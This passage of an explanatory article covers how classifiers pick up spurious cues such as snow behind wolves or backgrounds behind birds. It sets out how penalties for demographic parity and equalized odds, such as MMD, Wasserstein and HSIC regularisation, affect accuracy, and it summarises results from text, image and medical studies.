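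Newer models aren't always less affected by context. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) altered the context of objects in images and found that this affected nearly all the models it tested, sometimes Qwen2.5-VL much more than the older LLaVA-NeXT. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026) tested models on images that defy common sense. LLaVA-NeXT-8B correctly answered 19 per cent of the questions about what kind of object appeared, and Llama 3.2 11B answered 32 per cent. Both models date from 2024, and scores on strange images alone can't separate the effect of the setting from the difficulty of the questions.

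*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (March 2026) compared how well models named objects in whole scenes and on a masked background. Masking the background raised a LLaVA model's accuracy from 62 to 71 per cent but lowered an InternVL model's from 91 to 76 per cent. InternVL's lead fell from 29 points to 5.

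## Can training enforce the right condition, and does accuracy improve?

A developer can push a classifier towards parity or equalized odds by penalising dependence on S during training. In experiments on text, the right penalty made classifiers less sensitive to S and more accurate where the link between S and the label had changed. The gains on photographs were small, and the wrong penalty often did harm. No such penalty can separate snow from wolves if every wolf in the training set has snow behind it and no husky does.

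### Adding a penalty to the training error

The usual recipe is to make the learning algorithm minimise

average loss + λ · D,

where D measures how strongly the predictions, or the network's internal description of the input, depend on S. The developer chooses the weight λ. With λ at zero this is ordinary training, and as λ grows the algorithm accepts more errors in exchange for less dependence. The developer needs to know S for the training examples, but the finished classifier works without it.

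Veitch and colleagues measure dependence by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It takes a family of smooth functions, compares each function's average under the two distributions and keeps the largest difference. For a yes-or-no S and Y, they define two penalties:

marginal = MMD( P(f(X) | S = 0), P(f(X) | S = 1) )

conditional = MMD( P(f(X) | S = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | S = 1, Y = 0) ) + MMD( P(f(X) | S = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | S = 1, Y = 1) )

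The marginal penalty is zero under parity and the conditional penalty is zero under equalized odds. Training goes through the data in small batches:

1. The network makes a prediction for every example in the batch.
2. The algorithm groups the predictions by S for the marginal penalty, or by S and Y for the conditional one.
3. It estimates the MMD between the groups.
4. It adds λ times the result to the batch's average loss and adjusts the network to lower the total.

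Theorem 3.2 tells the developer which penalty to use, given the causal structure.

For yes-or-no answers, the MMD is proportional to the gap between the two groups' shares of "yes", so the earlier 1,000 photographs can show how the penalties work. The table compares three rules, with gaps as fractions.

| Rule | Training errors | Marginal gap | Sum of conditional gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the snow | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
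| Follow the anatomy | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Always answer "wolf" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With the conditional penalty, the anatomy rule has the lowest total of the three rules for any λ above 0.025. With the marginal penalty, it has the lowest total only if λ is between about 0.11 and 0.63. The snow rule has the lowest total below that range and the useless rule has the lowest above it, because the marginal penalty also penalizes the anatomy rule for the real difference in how many wolves each background contains.

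### Comparing scores rank by rank

Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019), in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, use a different distance. Let q₀(τ) be the score below which a share τ of the predictions in group S = 0 falls, and q₁(τ) the same for S = 1. The penalty is

W² = ∫ (q₀(τ) − q₁(τ))² dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

For two groups of equal size, the Wasserstein distance here is the average squared difference between scores of the same rank. Scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 in one group and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 in the other give (0.01 + 0 + 0.09) / 3, or about 0.033. This distance responds to every change in a score, whereas the share of "yes" answers changes only when a score crosses 0.5 and so gives the training algorithm little guidance.

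The penalty favours parity when it is applied to the scores. Risser and colleagues also apply it to the squared errors and relate that version to equalized odds, but the two conditions differ. Suppose a classifier misses 10 per cent of positive cases and raises false alarms on 30 per cent of negative ones in both groups. It satisfies equalized odds, but if 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other are positive, it errs on 12 per cent of the first group and 28 per cent of the second. The error penalty would push training to close that gap.

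The results depended on whether the groups really differed. On census data, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, the parity penalty raised the ratio between the sexes' rates of positive predictions from 0.37 to 0.68 and cut accuracy from 82 to 78 per cent. Some loss was to be expected, since recorded incomes in the test data also differed between the sexes.

In another test, a network had to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. The researchers turned about half the images upside down and mislabelled 65 per cent of the upside-down 7s in the training set. The upright and upside-down groups were otherwise alike and the test labels were correct, so parity was the right condition, as it was for the hospital with undiagnosed patients. With the penalty, the network correctly classified 91 per cent of the upside-down digits from 5 to 9, up from 83 per cent without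 it, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

On photographs of celebrities, large weights made training erratic. Across repeated runs, the predictions were sometimes close to parity but inaccurate, and sometimes neither close to parity nor accurate.

### What happens when the penalty doesn't match

Veitch and colleagues tested their penalties on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In one experiment they planted a nuisance variable by tossing a coin for each Amazon clothing review and altering the words "the" and "a" to mark the result, for example by turning "the" into "thexxxxx". They then chose reviews so that the coin agreed with the label (a good or bad rating) 30 per cent of the time, so the coin helped predict the label.

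Because the researchers had planted the cue, they could reverse it in every test review and count how many of the classifier's answers changed. The conditional penalty is the right one here because a reviewer's opinion shapes the text. It reduced the share of changed answers to 1.4 per cent with little effect on accuracy. The lowest share with the marginal penalty was 2.8 per cent, and strong marginal penalties made the classifier much less accurate.

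In a more natural experiment, S was the star rating, as a stand-in for the review's tone. One classifier predicted whether readers found a review helpful, which the text influences. Another predicted whether the product had the tag "Clothing", which influences the text. To create the association, the researchers selected reviews for the clothing task and set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews in the helpfulness task. (Different thresholds are closer to biased labelling than to a common cause, but they also call for parity.)

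The researchers then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. In each task, the matching penalty made the predictions change less. The marginal penalty made the clothing classifier more sensitive to the swaps than it was without a penalty. Swapping adjectives is only one way to alter tone, so a classifier that passes this test may still respond to other changes in tone.

The matching penalty also improved accuracy when the association between tone and label changed. Tone and label agreed in 30 per cent of the training reviews. When they agreed in 80 per cent of the test reviews, the ordinary helpfulness classifier did worse than random guessing. Classifiers with the matching penalty were more accurate on those test reviews, though they were somewhat less accurate on reviews like those in the training set.

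In a third dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "not". Because the writers wrote each sentence to fit a given label, the conditional penalty is again the right one. It raised accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the classifier did worst, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave the same answer every time, which satisfies equalized odds perfectly.

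### Shapes, cats and dogs

Adversarial debiasing replaces the distance with a second network, which learns to predict S from the first network's internal representation R. The first network learns to classify well while making the second one fail, which pushes R towards independence from S. Reimers and colleagues argue for independence given the label instead, R ⊥ S | Y.

Their proof uses the linear model described earlier, in which S = αX* + noise and a perfect prediction is ζX*. The covariance between the prediction and S is then

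ζ · α · Var(X*).

Training can't change α or the variance, so it can reduce this number only by lowering ζ, which makes the classifier's output depend less on the animal. Given the label, X* is constant, so the covariance is zero. The unconditional penalty therefore applies to the perfect classifier, but the conditional one does not.

They first tested the idea on 600 tiny images in which every cross was green and every square violet. In the test images, colour and shape were independent. A network trained to recognise shape without a penalty had an average accuracy of 81.9 per cent over 100 runs. An unconditional penalty based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), another measure of dependence, lowered the average to 74.4 per cent, while the conditional version raised it to 84.6 per cent. Four earlier adversarial methods scored between 73.6 and 77.1 per cent.

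Added noise made S, the measured average colour, vary a little within each shape, so the conditional penalty could have an effect even though colour and shape coincided in training. The researchers also chose each method's settings with the help of validation images in which colour and shape were independent. A developer who has such images could train on them directly.

The other test used photographs of cats and dogs. Reimers and colleagues varied the share of dogs with dark fur in the training photographs and gave the same share of cats light fur, then tested on a balanced set. Each figure below is the average accuracy of three runs, in per cent.

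| Dogs with dark fur, and cats with light fur | No penalty | Unconditional HSIC | Conditional HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| 10% | 80.0 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| 20% | 84.5 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| 50% | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| 90% | 77.3 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| 100% | 61.2 | 60.6 | 61.6 |

The conditional penalty gave higher accuracy than the unconditional one at every level of bias, by up to 4.2 points. It did little compared with no penalty, changing accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.8 points in the eight biased sets where both species had both fur colours. Counterexamples had a much larger effect, since replacing a tenth of the animals with dark dogs and light cats raised accuracy by 17 points without any penalty.

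### When every wolf stands in snow

The top and bottom rows of that table match the original wolf and husky photographs. S doesn't vary within a label in those photographs, so every classifier satisfies equalized odds and has a conditional penalty of zero. A pure snow detector also makes no training errors, so it has the lowest possible total for any λ.

The marginal penalty fails differently. Suppose half the photographs show wolves, and a classifier answers "wolf" for a share t of the wolves and a smaller share u of the huskies. Its training error is (1 − t + u) / 2. Since all the wolves and none of the huskies are in snow, its marginal gap is t − u. The total is therefore

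(1 − t + u) / 2 + λ(t − u) = 1/2 + (λ − 1/2)(t − u).

Only the difference t − u matters. If λ is below 1/2, training maximizes this difference, and the snow detector achieves the maximum. If λ is above 1/2, training reduces the difference to zero, which makes the classifier useless. No value of λ makes the anatomy rule score best on its own, though it ties with the snow detector if it separates the training photographs perfectly.

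Recording the amount of snow would help slightly, because the amount varies between wolf pictures. The conditional penalty could then discourage a response to how much snow there is, though still not a response to whether there is any.

### What information breaks the tie

Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa and colleagues built in 2020 by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water, shows how much a few counterexamples can do. According to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), its training set has these four groups:

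| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

About 95 per cent of each kind of bird appears on the expected background. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier with high worst-group accuracy comes close to equalized odds, because it correctly classifies nearly all birds of each kind on either background.

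One method, Group DRO, trains the network on the group with the highest loss instead of on the average. In the background-swapping paper's tests, its worst-group accuracy was 82.2 per cent when the training data included all four groups, and 27.6 per cent without the 240 birds on unexpected backgrounds.

The difficulty of the training examples matters as well as the number of counterexamples. *Mind the Tail* (2026) trained networks on subsets of Waterbirds. A random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3 per cent, and a random selection with more birds on unexpected backgrounds gave 63.7 per cent. With the same numbers from each group, picking the hardest examples gave 52.2 per cent and picking easy ones gave 64.0 per cent.

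If counterexamples don't exist, a developer can make them by putting the same animal on a new background. Veitch and colleagues point out that training on such pairs enforces invariance directly, so it avoids the gap between independence and invariance. But the developer has to know which part of the picture is background, and the network may learn to recognise traces of the editing. Realistic edits to text are often hard to produce.

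Photographs from other places can also help, but only if snow and species are linked differently there. Adding sites where every wolf stands in snow would not help, however many there were.

The remaining source is knowledge from outside the dataset. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) gave a vision-language model extra training to make its image descriptions insensitive to backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed above 90 per cent even when every training bird matched its background. This is consistent with the calculation for the wolves, because the information that separated birds from backgrounds came from the earlier training.

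### When nobody has recorded the nuisance variable

All these penalties need a value of S for each training example, but most photographs don't come with one. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which proposes a way to find the groups automatically, sorts earlier methods by whether they need group labels for the training images, only for the validation images, or not at all.

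Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, use the bias itself to recover S:

1. They train an ordinary network, which picks up the shortcut.
2. They sort its internal representations into clusters and treat each cluster as a value of S.
3. They train a new network with a penalty based on those values.

Let zᵢ be the new network's representation of picture i, scaled to length 1, so that zᵢ · zⱼ is high when two pictures look alike to the network. The penalty for picture i is

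α · (average of zᵢ · zⱼ over pictures with the same S) − β · (average of zᵢ · zⱼ over pictures with the same label but a different S).

The method pushes apart pictures that share a background and pulls together pictures of the same animal on different backgrounds. If S and Y coincide, no pictures qualify for the second average, so the method has the same limit as the others. It also assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature, and that the developer has an unbiased validation set for choosing α and β.

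A language model can propose shortcuts that a text classifier might use. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had one write short programs that each test for a surface pattern, such as a negation in the second sentence. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data, then edited each pattern out of some examples to see whether the classifier's answer changed. On the contradiction task, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and a similar model, RoBERTa, relied on six. Neither model relied on the remaining pattern, although the odds of a label were ten times higher when it was present.

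They then used the patterns as stand-ins for S when training BERT to recognise toxic comments. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, about the same as the 70.1 per cent earlier researchers reached with hand-made group labels. The method can find only cues that a short program can detect, which excludes topic and style. An edit may also change more than the intended pattern.

### Why a penalty can't help on similar data

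So far the aim has been accuracy under changed conditions. If new cases follow the same distribution as the training data, removing group information that the network would otherwise use does harm. The proof by Jones and colleagues has three steps, with X_D again standing for the disease features and X_S for the group features:

1. With enough data, ordinary training uses the features that help to predict the label and ignores the rest. If it uses X_S, then X_S must carry information about the label that X_D lacks.
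2. A representation that is independent of S can't use X_S, so it loses that information.
3. If the test data have the same distribution, the lost information would have been useful there as well.

The loss may appear in the classifier's confidence rather than its error rate. Step 2 also needs an assumption like faithfulness, because the classifier that combined snow with the direction an animal faced used the snow even though its output was independent of it. With little data, the result may not apply, because a penalty can then reduce overfitting.

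Jones and colleagues tested this on the eleven pairings of medical images and patient characteristics from the underdiagnosis experiment. When training and test images came from the same source, an adversarial penalty left accuracy roughly unchanged or lowered it for both groups.

They then introduced a bias into the training images of one group and tested on unaltered images. In separate experiments they blurred half of that group's positive images, removed half of them, or relabelled half as negative. The penalty helped the affected group only when the bias was blurring and the group was easy to recognise from the images, as it is in chest X-rays. It helped little against the other two biases. When the group was hard to recognise, the penalty reduced accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the features that revealed the group overlapped with the signs of disease.

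Removing positive cases from one group is selection by label and group, which calls for equalized odds. But a conditional version of the penalty showed the same trends and didn't solve the problem either, which counts against the view that choosing the right condition is enough.

### When a spurious feature improves prediction

A proof in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* shows when relying on a spurious feature must increase the error in use. Let h be the prediction, and let h̄ be its average over the spurious features for given core features. If the spurious features carry no information about Y in use beyond what the core features carry, then

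E[(h − Y)²] = E[(h̄ − Y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The last term is the variation that the spurious features cause. It can't be negative, so a developer who replaced h with h̄ would never do worse. But the equation holds only when the "if" condition is met, and a feature that doesn't cause the label can still provide information that no other feature does.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study this case with a simple model. An outcome has two causes, C and U, but the developer observes only C and a third variable V:

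Y = U + C + noise, V = U − C + noise.

All the causes and noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. V doesn't influence Y, but V + C is a noisy measurement of U. V is like a laboratory measurement that reflects a patient's hidden condition. The best prediction from C alone has a mean squared error of 2, and adding V lowers the error to 1.5.

Whether V still helps elsewhere depends on what has changed. If the measurement becomes noisier by a variance of d, the error with V rises to 1.5 + d/4, so the model does worse than C alone once d exceeds 2. If instead the average of U shifts by m, V helps more than before, because the error is 1.5 + m²/4 with V and 2 + m² without it.

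Zuo and Wang therefore let the choice of whether to use V depend on the environment. Their method learns from several training environments which patterns in the features, such as variances and correlations, indicate that V is still reliable. In a new environment, it computes the same statistics from unlabelled data to decide whether to keep or drop V. This beat fixed choices in simulations and two applications, though the gains on census data were small.

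The method needs training environments in which the proxy failed, and it can't distinguish changes that look alike. If V's average rises by 3, either U has risen and the developer should keep V, or the instrument has drifted and the developer should drop V. Similarly, unlabelled photographs from a new region can show that snow is less common there, but not whether the animals standing in it are still mostly wolves.
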